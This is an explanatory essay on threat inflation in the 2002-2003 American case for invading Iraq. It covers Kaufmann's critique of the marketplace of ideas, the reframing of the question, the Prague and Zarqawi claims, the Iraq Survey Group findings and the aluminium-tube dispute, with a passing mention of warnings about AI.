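# Threat Inflation over Iraqi Weapons, and Whether It Recurs in Claims about AI

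## What threat inflation is, and what was claimed about Iraq

Threat inflation is the practice of describing a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Political scientists use the term mostly for foreign policy, and one of their main cases is the American debate over Iraq in 2002 and 2003. President George W. Bush and senior officials argued that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and might use them on the United States or give them to terrorists. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. American investigators then searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles of these weapons.

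Governments often misjudge their enemies, but Iraq interests scholars because inspectors and analysts contradicted the officials before the war, some of them in public, with little effect. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004) argued that the information needed to refute nearly all of the officials' claims existed before the invasion, both inside and outside the government. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) now raise a similar problem, because a few companies and agencies hold some of the evidence and outsiders have to decide how far to trust their account of it.

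### The marketplace of ideas

Many scholars thought that democracies had a defence against this kind of failure. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who expected citizens to be reluctant to risk "all the calamities of war", a phrase that *Democratic Wars of Choice and the Marketplace of Ideas* takes as its starting point. Its modern form, the marketplace of ideas, comes mainly from the political scientists Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera. On this view, wars take voters' taxes and lives, so the median voter (the one in the middle of the range of opinion, whose support makes a majority) has a strong reason to examine any argument for war and reject one that serves only a narrow interest. Leaders cannot escape this scrutiny, because the press, independent experts and the political opposition test their reasoning in public. A leader who expects this should drop a weak argument before making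 it.

Snyder had in mind a kind of weak argument called the "myth of empire", which holds that expansion makes a state safer. In *Imperial Temptations*, Snyder wrote that such myths had driven every major case of imperial overstretch and that many of them reappeared in the Bush administration's strategy.

The theory has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that open debate stops most bad arguments from winning. Snyder makes the weaker claim that democracies correct their errors quickly once experience exposes them, but Kaufmann thinks the reasoning about the median voter implies the strong version as well. The invasion of Iraq is evidence against only the strong version. The test of the weak version is how quickly opinion changed afterwards, and it changed slowly. In polls from early 2004, about a year after the invasion, 57 percent of Americans still believed that Iraq had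 possessed WMD. Kaufmann did allow that a lasting public reluctance to fight similar wars would count in the theory's favour.

Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, disputes the premise that voters bear the burden of war. Since the end of the draft, American wars have killed only volunteers and foreigners, and most citizens pay for a failed war through slightly higher taxes or public debt. Learning enough about another country's missiles to judge a threat takes a lot of time and effort, and a single voter gains almost nothing from it. Most people reasonably stay ignorant and rely on the government, or on analysts with ties to it. If Friedman is right, the marketplace of ideas can fail even when the press and the opposition do their jobs. The Iraq debate fits this account fairly well, since the administration also forecast a short and cheap occupation, and hardly anyone challenged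 the forecast.

Sometimes the examination barely happens. Van Evera, whose *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (2002) is about how states and societies fail to evaluate themselves, calls this "non-evaluation". People in power ignore or suppress contrary assessments from their own staff, and use their influence over the news to keep attention on their own arguments. Kaufmann thought the Iraq debate resembled this.

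### Four signs of threat inflation

Every threat assessment involves some ambiguity, so a definition of threat inflation has to distinguish it from ordinary caution. Kaufmann gives four signs of inflation. He illustrates one of them, circular logic, with an example from Iraq, and later pages of his article contain material for examples of the other three.

1. Claims outside the range of ambiguity that disinterested experts would credit as plausible. In September 2002 Bush stated as a fact that Iraq "possesses biological and chemical weapons", while the Defense Intelligence Agency was reporting that it had no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical ones.
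2. A consistent pattern of worst-case assertions on factual issues that are logically unrelated or only weakly related. Whether an Iraqi spy met a September 11 hijacker in Prague has no bearing on whether Iraq could make a nuclear bomb, yet officials gave the alarming answer to both.
3. Double standards in evaluating intelligence, in a way that favours worst-case assessments. Officials cited the testimony of Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and former weapons chief, that Iraq had lied to inspectors, and did not release the same man's statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons.
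4. Circular logic. Officials treated Saddam's hostile intentions as evidence that the weapons existed, and the weapons as evidence of the intentions.

Kaufmann joins the four criteria with "or", so a claim needs to meet only one to count as threat inflation, and he finds all four in the Iraq case. Anyone who reads the speeches can spot a circular argument or a run of worst-case claims. But readers can't tell whether a claim exceeds the plausible range, or whether officials held two reports to different standards, without knowing what the experts and the reports said, and much of that was secret in 2002. A run of worst-case claims is also not conclusive evidence of inflation, because a regime could in principle be as bad as feared on every count. Kaufmann calls such a pattern an unlikely result of disinterested analysis, not an impossible one.

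Thrall and Cramer, who edited a volume of research on the subject, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern beyond what disinterested analysis would justify. This comes close to Kaufmann's first sign and has the same weakness, because someone must decide who is disinterested. On Iraq, the people with the best information mostly worked either for the government making the claims or for the international inspectors whose competence that government disputed. Under both definitions, however, whether a claim is inflated depends on the evidence available when officials made it, not on whether it later proved true.

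### Inflation, lying, error and caution

An engineer inspecting a dam above a town would be lying if she found no cracks but reported some. If she reports a leak because her gauge is faulty, she has made an honest error, and she will withdraw the report when a colleague finds the fault. If she puts the chance of a collapse this winter at one in two hundred, tells the council so, and still advises lowering the water because people live below, she is being prudently cautious. If she holds the same estimate but tells the council only that the dam could burst tonight, she is inflating the threat.

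A speaker can inflate a threat without saying anything false. Friedman gives the example of a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope who hears a warning about avalanches, with stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The speaker has described a real possibility without saying how likely it is. People can also inflate a threat by lying, or while sincerely believing what they say, and scholars still dispute which the Bush administration did. The hardest distinction to draw is between inflation and caution, especially, as Friedman says, when the speaker's job is to warn.

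Threat deflation is the opposite error, playing down a danger that the evidence supports. In *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of lecture notes on the causes of war, Van Evera says that underestimating another state's hostility can lead to war, just as exaggerating it can. Checking claims only for exaggeration would therefore be a poor guide to safety.

### The claims, and why they succeeded

In the summer of 2002 the administration began a public campaign for preventive war, meaning a war to stop a danger that might arise later rather than an attack already under way. Kaufmann sorts its case into four claims. The first was that Saddam was an almost uniquely reckless aggressor whom the United States could not deter. The second was that he was working with al-Qaeda and had even helped it carry out the attacks of September 11, 2001. The third was that he was close to acquiring nuclear weapons,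 and the fourth was that he already held chemical and biological weapons that could devastate American cities or troops. Vice President Dick Cheney declared in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" on this last point.

Kaufmann argues that the nuclear claim mattered most because only a nuclear attack could frighten Americans more than September 11 had. But an Iraqi nuclear weapon would threaten Americans at home only if Saddam would use it against them or give it to someone who would, so the case for war also depended heavily on claims about his character and his allies. Kaufmann concludes that virtually none of the claims held up.

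Kaufmann offers five reasons why they succeeded all the same:

- Officials changed the question in debate, from containing Iraq within its region to deterring a direct attack on the United States.
- The White House controlled the intelligence, and could publish favourable analyses and hold back the others.
- Presidents enjoy great authority in foreign policy, which gave officials more credibility than their critics whatever the merits of the criticism.
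- The press, independent experts and the opposition party failed to check the claims, and may lack the power to do so.
- The shock of September 11 created an atmosphere of crisis that may have made the public less sceptical.

Only the last of these depends on a rare event. Kaufmann argues that the others are part of the structure of American politics, so nobody should be confident that the failure will not happen again. Kaufmann also concedes that a single case cannot show whether Iraq was typical or an outlier. Thrall and Cramer report no neat consensus among scholars on why the inflation worked, and compare four rival schools of explanation: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism.

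### From the 1991 war to the final report

The dispute over Iraq's weapons was more than a decade old when the campaign began. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq* covers the dispute through the 1990s, and its *Disarming Saddam* covers 2002 and 2003.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1990 | Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. |
| January to February 1991 | A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. |
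| 3 April 1991 | In Resolution 687 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its WMD and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. Sanctions would stay until it did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took charge of nuclear inspections and a special commission, UNSCOM, of the rest. |
| July to August 1995 | Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme. Hussein Kamel then defected, and inspectors learned that Iraq had turned biological agents into weapons and had begun a crash nuclear programme in 1990. |
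| 16 December 1998 | After years of Iraqi obstruction the inspectors withdrew, hours before three days of US and British air strikes. |
| March 1999 | A UN panel judged that the bulk of the banned programmes was gone but that important questions remained open. |
| 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. |
| 29 January 2002 | Bush named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil" with Iran and North Korea. |
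| October 2002 | The US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, their joint written judgment with dissents. Congress authorised force, with 77 senators and 296 representatives in favour by Kaufmann's count. |
| November 2002 | The Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" in Resolution 1441. Inspectors from the IAEA and from UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, began work on the 27th. |
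| 5 February 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell presented US intelligence to the Security Council. |
| 18 to 19 March 2003 | The inspectors left after more than 900 inspections at more than 500 sites, and the United States invaded. |
| October 2003 | David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, gave Congress an interim report: no stocks of weapons so far. |
| January 2004 | Kay resigned, and said of the weapons, "I don't think they existed." |
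| 30 September 2004 | Kay's successor, Charles Duelfer, published the Group's final report. |

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Iraq Survey Group to find out what had happened to the weapons. By the CIA's account, the Group worked from May 2003 to September 2004. Senator Carl Levin said it had some 1,750 people, who had visited 1,200 suspect sites, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 6 October 2004, published as *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005).

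The Group's key findings, which begin with the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, contradict the nuclear claim. Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and the Group saw no evidence of concerted efforts to restart it. Iraq's ability to restart it declined over time. Iraq also destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and there were no credible indications that it made chemical munitions again. Only a small number of old, abandoned ones were found. The Group judged that Iraq did not abandon its biological programme until late 1995, and found no direct evidence of plans for a new one after 1996.

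Other findings gave critics of the war less support. Saddam wanted to rebuild his WMD once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran, although he had no written plan. Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months of deciding to, and set up an elementary biological weapons programme within weeks or months. It was developing missiles that exceeded the range limit. Its intelligence service ran secret laboratories that tested poisons, including on people, though the Group had no evidence that the laboratories made chemical or biological weapons.

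Senators drew opposite conclusions from the same report. John Warner, the Republican chairman, stressed Saddam's intentions and his capacity to revive production. Levin, a Democrat, answered that the country had not gone to war over future intentions. Levin's argument was the stronger one, because officials had claimed that the weapons already existed. The Group attributed Iraq's failure to resume chemical production to Saddam's wish to end sanctions or his fear of an attack if anyone discovered the weapons. This finding also bears on the claim about deterrence, since threats can influence a ruler who holds back for such reasons.

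Duelfer told the senators that he could not yet say definitively whether Iraq had moved material abroad before the war, and that it was still difficult to reach a conclusion about mobile biological production. He did not expect anyone to find militarily significant stocks. Documents were scarce by design, because Saddam often guided his ministers by hints, and the prisoners who explained his policy had reasons to lie. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004), which excerpts and discusses Duelfer's work, Saddam said that he had kept it unclear whether he had WMD to deter Iran.

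Finding empty depots after the invasion does not by itself prove inflation, because analysts in 2002 could not open depots or question ministers as investigators in occupied Iraq later could. According to a reconstruction by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the consensus of US agencies in early 2002 was that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's capability, and that some chemical or biological weapons could remain, though no direct evidence showed that they did. Kaufmann grants that many experts thought active chemical and biological programmes likely before the inspectors returned. On those weapons, officials exaggerated mainly by presenting a reasonable suspicion as a certainty. They had much less evidence for a nuclear programme or an alliance with al-Qaeda.

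## How the question changed from containing Saddam Hussein to stopping a terrorist attack

For most of the 1990s, Americans debated the threat Iraq posed to its neighbours. The US pursued containment, using sanctions, air patrols, inspections and nearby American forces to keep Saddam from rearming or invading anyone again. According to Kaufmann, few experts doubted that American power had deterred him since 1991, and most thought it would continue to do so without regime change.

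Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, took this view in a Foreign Affairs article in 2000. She wrote that if regimes such as Iraq and North Korea acquired WMD, the weapons would be unusable, because "any attempt to use them will bring national obliteration". She already wanted the United States to help Saddam's opponents remove him, but saw no need for panic. In a later interview published by the Miller Center (2026), she gave security reasons for the decision to overthrow him: he was defying UN resolutions, firing on American aircraft, escaping sanctions and, officials believed, rapidly rebuilding his weapons. Most of this was already true in 2000, when she was recommending deterrence.

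The consensus on containment was less solid than Kaufmann suggests. In *War in Iraq*, the strategy scholar Lawrence Freedman (2004) writes that containment was failing by 1997, as smuggling weakened the sanctions and Russia, China and France lost interest in enforcing them. In January 1998 Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who would run the Pentagon under Bush, signed an open letter calling for Saddam's removal. Voters were also less settled on containment than officials and experts were. In a poll that November, 70 percent said that if the United States used force it should aim to overthrow Saddam, and 25 percent said it should aim to support the UN.

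### How a minority can win by changing the question

Supporters of an invasion had been trying since 1998, without much success, to persuade these experts that containment would fail. Kaufmann argues that they won in 2002 by issue reframing, or making a different question the main one. Kaufmann calls this Arrovian issue manipulation, after the economist Kenneth Arrow.

Arrow proved that when voters rank three or more options, no voting rule that meets a few modest fairness conditions can always combine their rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. Suppose a third of a legislature ranks containment first, inspections second and war third. Another third ranks inspections first, war second and containment third, and the rest rank war first, containment second and inspections third. Two-thirds then favour containment over inspections, two-thirds favour inspections over war, and two-thirds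 favour war over containment. Each option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

The political scientist William Riker studied how politicians exploit this. A party that keeps losing on one issue can raise a second issue that divides the majority. If enough voters come to think the second issue matters more, part of the majority switches sides without changing its mind about the first. The method works best when few people hold firm views on the new issue, and it can work even on people who see what is happening.

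In an invented example, 100 voters first consider whether the United States can keep Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and 60 prefer containment while 40 want to remove Saddam by force. The main question then becomes whether to remove him before he attacks an American city. Now 25 of the 60 switch to supporting removal and 3 of the 40 stop supporting it, so support for removal rises from 40 to 62.

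| Voters | On Iraq's neighbours | On an attack on America |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Contain | Contain |
| 25 | Contain | Remove by force |
| 37 | Remove by force | Remove by force |
| 3 | Remove by force | Contain |

The side that had 40 votes now has 62, even though 60 voters would still choose containment if a pollster asked the old question again. The leaders of the old majority are also in trouble, because if they adopted the popular position on the new question, they would lose many of the 35 voters who still oppose it.

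Riker's main historical example is slavery. Between 1800 and 1856 the party of commerce and industry, under its various names, won only two of fifteen presidential elections against the party of farmers. Then slavery replaced economic policy as the main issue, the Democrats split over it in 1860, and the Republicans dominated national politics for most of the next seventy years. They used that power to pass a commercial programme that may never have had majority support.

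Kaufmann thinks Iraq was even easier to reframe. Most Americans had no settled opinion on Saddam's intentions, and a politician who suggested that a foreign enemy might not be planning an attack risked looking weak. People who came to believe that Saddam wanted to kill Americans also needed less evidence that he was building the weapons to do it. Kaufmann admits he has no evidence that officials planned their campaign in Riker's terms, but he thinks it was the natural tactic for anyone trying to overturn a settled policy.

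### Whether threats could deter Saddam

Shifting the question to stopping a terrorist attack strengthened the case for war only if Saddam was reckless enough to ignore the retaliation that Rice described, or could avoid it by attacking secretly through terrorists.

The best-known argument that Saddam was reckless came from outside the administration. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had handled Persian Gulf affairs on the National Security Council, published *The Threatening Storm* in September 2002. That same month, he called Saddam "unintentionally suicidal" in *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred* (Pollack 2002). Pollack thought Saddam did not want to die but kept taking risks he didn't understand, because he knew little of the outside world and his frightened aides told him only good news. *The Threatening Storm* supports this with seven decisions between 1974 and 1993, and Kaufmann disputes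 all seven.

The invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the most important. Pollack argues that Saddam was ready to fight the United States and expected to win, relying on interviews that his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, gave after the war. Kaufmann answers that Aziz had every reason to blame others and contradicted himself. Eight days before the invasion the American ambassador, April Glaspie, had told Saddam that Washington had "no opinion" on his border dispute with Kuwait. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, two scholars who opposed the war, drew the same conclusion. "Deterrence did not fail in this case; it was never tried," wrote Mearsheimer and Walt (2002), in *Can Saddam Be Contained?*

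Saddam's refusal to leave Kuwait is harder for the critics to explain, because by then the threat of war was plain. Mearsheimer and Walt point out that Congress was divided, that most Western experts expected the Iraqi army to fight well, and that Saddam offered to withdraw once bombing had shown him his mistake. This makes his error an ordinary one, but it was still the kind of miscalculation that worried Pollack.

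The two sides also disagree about a letter that the first President Bush wrote in January 1991. In it he warned Iraq against using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oilfields or sponsoring terrorism, and promised "the strongest possible response" if it did. Iraq set fire to the oilfields, so Pollack concludes that the gravest kind of American threat had failed. Kaufmann replies that Secretary of State James Baker, who delivered the letter, understood the nuclear threat to cover only chemical attacks on American troops, and that nobody in Washington demanded retaliation when the wells burned. Pollack's reading is possible, since the letter does mention the oilfields. But in 2002 Americans were worried about chemical, biological and nuclear attack, and Saddam had used no such weapons in 1991, even while his army was collapsing. Pollack suggests that the coalition advanced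 too fast for him to use them. Mearsheimer and Walt cite Iraqi officials who said that the nuclear threat had stopped him, including Aziz, whose statements about Kuwait Kaufmann did not accept.

The last episode Pollack cites, an alleged Iraqi plot to kill former President Bush in Kuwait in 1993, comes closest to the terrorist attack feared in 2002. Kaufmann considers the evidence weak. Two of the seventeen suspects confessed, but probably under torture, and experts disputed the FBI's claim that the bomb's firing device was Iraqi. Freedman, who also criticizes how the administration used intelligence, writes that Iraq's guilt was not in doubt. If Freedman is right, Saddam did once risk American retaliation for revenge.

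The episodes show that Saddam often misread his enemies, especially when their signals were vague, but not that he would ignore a clear threat of destruction. Pollack had worrying evidence that Kaufmann's list leaves out, including secret orders for a missile unit to fire chemical and biological warheads at Israel if the coalition marched on Baghdad. Since nobody outside Iraq knew of the orders, they could not have deterred anyone and must have been for revenge. That is a reason to fear what Saddam would do if he were invaded. In October 2002, the CIA similarly judged that the probability of an unprovoked Iraqi attack in the foreseeable future was low, but thought that Saddam would be "much less constrained" if he decided that he could no longer prevent an American attack.

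Pollack still worried mainly about the region. He thought a nuclear-armed Saddam would use the bomb to keep the United States out while he conquered or blackmailed his neighbours, and conceded that Saddam might not launch it immediately. His argument was about containing Saddam, but it gave respectable support to the phrase "cannot be deterred", which officials were using to talk about attacks on American cities.

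Liberals trusted Pollack partly because he was not one of Bush's people and had changed his mind. In 1999 he had co-written an article defending containment as the best available policy. He told the Washington File, in *U.S. Expert Says Only War Will Stop Iraqi Nuclear Threat* (2002), that he had come to favour war "very reluctantly", and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books found his conclusions less uncompromising than the subtitle of his book, *The Case for Invading Iraq*. At least ten members of Congress cited him in hearings to explain their support for war. By then the question had changed even for many opponents of an invasion. Mearsheimer and Walt noticed that these opponents accepted that Saddam could not be deterred, and argued only that inspectors could disarm him instead.

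### The Prague meeting and the Zarqawi claim

The other half of the case was that Saddam could strike through al-Qaeda. The most dramatic claim was that Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, had met the Iraqi intelligence officer Ahmad al-Ani in Prague in April 2001. This claim came from one informant of the Czech intelligence service, who identified Atta only after newspapers had printed his photograph, about five months after the supposed meeting. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2006) and Levin's Senate speech *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (2014) give enough dates to compare Vice President Cheney's statements with what the agencies knew at the time.

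| Cheney in public | What US agencies had by then |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2001: the meeting is "pretty well confirmed" | The single informant's report |
| 8 September 2002: reporting "places him in Prague", and it is "credible" | CIA, June: reports are contradictory and Atta's travels unverified. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), July: no photograph, immigration record or other document puts him there at the time |
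| 14 September 2003: "We just don't know" | CIA, January: "increasingly skeptical". CIA officers in the field, March: not one US government expert claims to have evidence of it |

Kaufmann writes that the FBI and CIA quickly concluded that no meeting had taken place, but the declassified record shows that they moved from uncertainty to strong doubt over about a year and never ruled the meeting out. Cheney's 2003 statement was therefore closer to the truth than Levin allows, though it omitted that nearly all the evidence was against a meeting. The two earlier statements cannot be defended this way. The FBI later traced Atta to a hotel in Virginia Beach on 4 April 2001 and a flat in Florida on 11 April, and found that someone had used his mobile phone to call Florida numbers around 9 April, the date of the alleged meeting. Even a real meeting would have proved little, since nobody knew what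 the two men were supposed to have discussed.

The claim about Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian terrorist, had more evidence behind it. Secretary of State Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq "harbors a deadly terrorist network" under Zarqawi, and named him at least 20 times, according to the news report *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*. The CIA believed that Zarqawi had come to Baghdad in May 2002, possibly for medical treatment. It knew that a foreign government had told the Iraqis about him, and that the Iraqis claimed they could not find him. Some of his associates were in the Kurdish north-east with the militant group Ansar al-Islam, but Baghdad had not controlled that region since 1991, and Ansar wanted to overthrow Saddam. CIA analysts thought Zarqawi's men could hardly stay in Iraq for long without the regime at least tolerating them, but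 wrote that they were unsure how far Baghdad was actively complicit.

Evidence gathered after the invasion contradicted claims of any such arrangement. Captured files showed that Iraqi intelligence had formed a committee in the spring of 2002 to hunt for Zarqawi, but had failed to catch him. In 2005 the CIA concluded that the regime had not harboured or knowingly ignored him. The Washington Times (2006) reported that President Bush was still asserting a link in August 2006.

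Whether Powell inflated the threat depends on what the agencies believed in February 2003, and the record is mixed. The Senate committee's 2008 report found that the intelligence of the time supported statements that Iraq had given Zarqawi a safe haven, and *Harboring al Qaeda*, in the Washington Examiner, used this finding to defend the administration. But *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, by the committee's chairman, Rockefeller (2008), reported that the intelligence did not support claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that it contradicted claims that Saddam was prepared to give terrorists WMD for attacks on the United States. These claims, which had changed the question from containing Saddam to stopping a terrorist attack, were among the least supported. The committee criticized the weapons claims less, and *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, in the Los Angeles Times,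 described them as largely consistent with what the agencies believed.

Officials also relied on some doubtful sources for the al-Qaeda claims. Bush said in October 2002 that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in "poisons and deadly gases". This came largely from a captive, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi. The DIA had warned in February 2002 that he was probably misleading his interrogators on purpose. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told senators in closed session in September 2002 that details of the training were second-hand or from sources of varying reliability. In open session in February 2003, he repeated the claim without that caveat. Al-Libi withdrew his story in 2004, saying he had made it up to escape mistreatment. Meanwhile, Kaufmann notes, the government kept secret the account of another captive, Abu Zubaydah, who had said that al-Qaeda's leaders had discussed working with Saddam and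 rejected the idea.

### What Americans came to believe

By late 2002, between 70 and 90 percent of Americans told pollsters that Saddam would sooner or later attack the United States with WMD. In polls between August 2002 and March 2003, 45 to 66 percent believed that he had helped the September 11 attackers. Freedman adds that in January 2003, 44 percent thought that some or most of the hijackers were Iraqi, though none were.

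Part of the apparent rise in the share of Americans who blamed Saddam for September 11 may come from a change in the polling questions. Just after the attacks, when people were asked to name a culprit themselves, only 3 percent named Iraq or Saddam. Most later questions suggested Saddam to them. When a poll in February 2003 offered a choice of answers, 20 percent said that Iraq was directly involved in the attacks and 56 percent said that it was working closely with al-Qaeda. Many people seem to have held a vague belief in a connection, which is roughly what officials had encouraged by mentioning Saddam and September 11 together. Americans who relied on certain news channels were more likely than others to hold such beliefs.

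Support for an invasion did not simply climb:

| Date | Support for invading | Support even without the UN or allies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | 74% | |
| June 2002 | | 20% |
| August 2002 | About 50% | 45% |
| March 2003 | 66% | 55% |

The few polls that offered other reasons for invading, such as rescuing the Iraqi people, promoting democracy or protecting oil supplies, found only small minorities in favour, which suggests that the fear of an attack mattered a great deal. No pollster seems to have asked whether Saddam could be deterred, although most of the argument for invading rested on the belief that he could not.

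### How much September 11 explains

Pollack told The Irish Times, in *Are the US terrified of nuclear exchanges with Iraq?*, that before September 11 people in Washington considered the idea of invading Iraq ridiculous. The attacks made it much easier to imagine another enemy killing Americans at home, and may also have made the public less sceptical. Kaufmann accepts both effects but doubts anyone can tell whether the war required them, since a different shock might have had the same result.

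In polls, support for an invasion was highest two months after the September 11 attacks and had dropped by about a third by August 2002, so the shock was wearing off when the administration's campaign began. The campaign probably caused much of the later recovery in support, although the UN debate and the build-up of troops came in the same months. Support never returned to its November 2001 level. About half the country already supported an invasion when the campaign began, and not all of that support was due to September 11. The political scientist Jon Western pointed out on the blog Duck of Minerva that a majority had favoured removing Saddam, with ground troops if necessary, as early as 1998. In his view, a decade of confrontation had prepared the public to believe the administration's case. Reframing the threat as terrorism therefore explains the shift among politicians and experts who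 had supported containment better than it explains the views of ordinary voters, many of whom had never been committed to containment.

Calling the change manipulative may still be unfair to the people who made it. Bush later said, "My vision shifted dramatically after September 11". Freedman takes this seriously because worst cases that had seemed far-fetched became more credible once a group had shown that it would kill thousands of Americans. But he also cites a report that about five hours after the Pentagon was hit, Rumsfeld asked for plans to strike Iraq, wanting to "sweep it all up". Some of these officials had been urging Saddam's removal since 1998. People who already want a policy can still sincerely find new reasons for it.

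A new question can be better than the one it replaces. Slavery deserved to replace tariffs as an issue, whatever the Republicans gained by it, and after September 11 any responsible government would have asked whether Iraq might help terrorists attack the United States. The 25 voters in the example were right to switch if the danger was real. Officials were at fault for how they answered the question. The intelligence agencies had examined it and thought an unprovoked attack unlikely. Tenet gave Congress that judgement in a letter on 7 October 2002, and the *Washington Post* reported it two days later. In polls that December, large majorities still expected Saddam to attack.

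## Aluminium tubes and uranium from Niger

To support the claim that Saddam was close to having a nuclear bomb, officials mainly cited Iraq's attempts to buy thousands of aluminium tubes and its reported efforts to get uranium from Niger. Kaufmann rejected both pieces of evidence in the summer of 2004, relying on newspapers, speeches and inspectors' reports. That July, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), for which staff interviewed more than 200 people and reviewed over 30,000 pages of documents. The committee agreed with Kaufmann that the nuclear case was weak, but disagreed with him about who inside the government had believed it. The committee is the more reliable source on such points because its investigators saw much of the secret record.

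### What a centrifuge needs from a tube

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is the slightly lighter uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and weapon designers usually want that share to be around 90 percent. To raise it, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into a gas centrifuge, where an upright tube called the rotor spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, so the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235, and the machine draws it off. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands of them in a chain, called a cascade, and runs them day and night for years.

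A rotor with an inside diameter of 74 millimetres has to turn about 90,000 times a minute, which moves its wall at some 350 metres a second, roughly the speed of sound. A weak rotor bursts, and a heavy or uneven one shakes itself apart, so designers look for a strong, light metal, a thin wall and very exact dimensions. A small artillery rocket also needs a strong, light tube, to withstand the pressure of the burning propellant. But it flies only once, so its wall can be thicker and small irregularities matter less.

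Iraq wanted tubes of 7075-T6 aluminium, an alloy strong enough for either purpose. UN resolutions banned it from importing such tubes in this size whatever it meant to do with them. The measurements are more revealing:

| | Metal | Outer diameter | Wall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy in 2001 and 2002 | 7075-T6 aluminium | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Rocket tubes Iraq declared to inspectors in 1996 | 7075-T6 aluminium | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
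| Closest rotor by the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe | Another aluminium alloy | 76.2 mm | 1 mm | 332 mm |
| Rotor of the older Beams type | Duralumin | 76.2 mm | 3.2 mm | About 900 mm |

The new tubes were identical to the rocket tubes. Their walls were more than three times as thick as those of Zippe's rotor, which would have tripled the weight on the bearings. They were closer to the Beams design, but nobody had ever run a cascade of Beams centrifuges, not even the Americans who invented them. Iraq had tried a Beams centrifuge in the 1980s and given up because it leaked and vibrated. By 1990 its engineers had a working centrifuge with a carbon-fibre rotor about twice as wide as the tubes.

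Iraq also asked its suppliers to anodise the tubes, giving the metal a protective layer of oxide. Bare aluminium already resists uranium gas, so anodising them would not help in a centrifuge, and specialists at the US Department of Energy thought it might cause problems. It would protect rocket tubes from corrosion, which had ruined thousands that Iraq stored outdoors.

The quantity was also odd. The Energy Department calculated that 10,000 to 20,000 rotors could supply two bombs a year, but Iraq usually asked for 60,000 tubes and sometimes for more than 100,000. CIA analysts replied that Iraq habitually ordered too much and expected to throw many away. Kaufmann gives the order as 120,000, twice the usual request, and says the tubes suited mortar shell casings. The tubes were actually for 81 mm rockets, and many armies use mortars of that calibre, which may explain the mistake.

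### How the CIA's view prevailed

At the start of 2001 the intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear programme. Then, The New York Times later reported, they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes from Hong Kong. On 10 April CIA analysts wrote that the tubes had little use except in enriching uranium, a conclusion that rested largely on the work of one centrifuge specialist. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, disagreed the next day. Its analysts thought the tubes were more likely for rockets or other conventional arms, partly because Iraq was haggling over the price with several suppliers, which seemed careless for a secret bomb project. They had not yet found an Iraqi weapon that the tubes fitted, but within a month they learned that the Nasser factory in Baghdad had used such tubes for 81 mm rockets since the 1980s. The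 factory had 160,000 of them in 1989, and inspectors found more than 66,000 still there in 1996.

Foreign authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000 tubes in June 2001, which let American analysts examine some. The CIA reported in July that the dimensions matched Zippe's centrifuge. Its comparison listed the walls of Zippe's rotors as up to 2.8 mm thick, and the Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the figure and found the CIA's case "very compelling". Energy Department analysts contacted Zippe, who said that none of his rotors had a wall thicker than 1 mm. Over the next year the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes, with no new evidence for its view. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not criticise them.

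The National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on foreign ground weapons, supported the CIA and judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The Center's analyst had not read the Energy Department's papers and did not know about the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq was copying and that used tubes of the same alloy and size. The Center later told the committee that light rockets of this kind typically use that alloy.

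The CIA's suspicion was reasonable on one point, because Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than rockets normally require. American rocket engineers told the committee that the tubes would still have made good rockets, and that inexperienced designers often ask for too much precision. Nobody in Washington could confirm in 2002 that this was why Iraq had done so.

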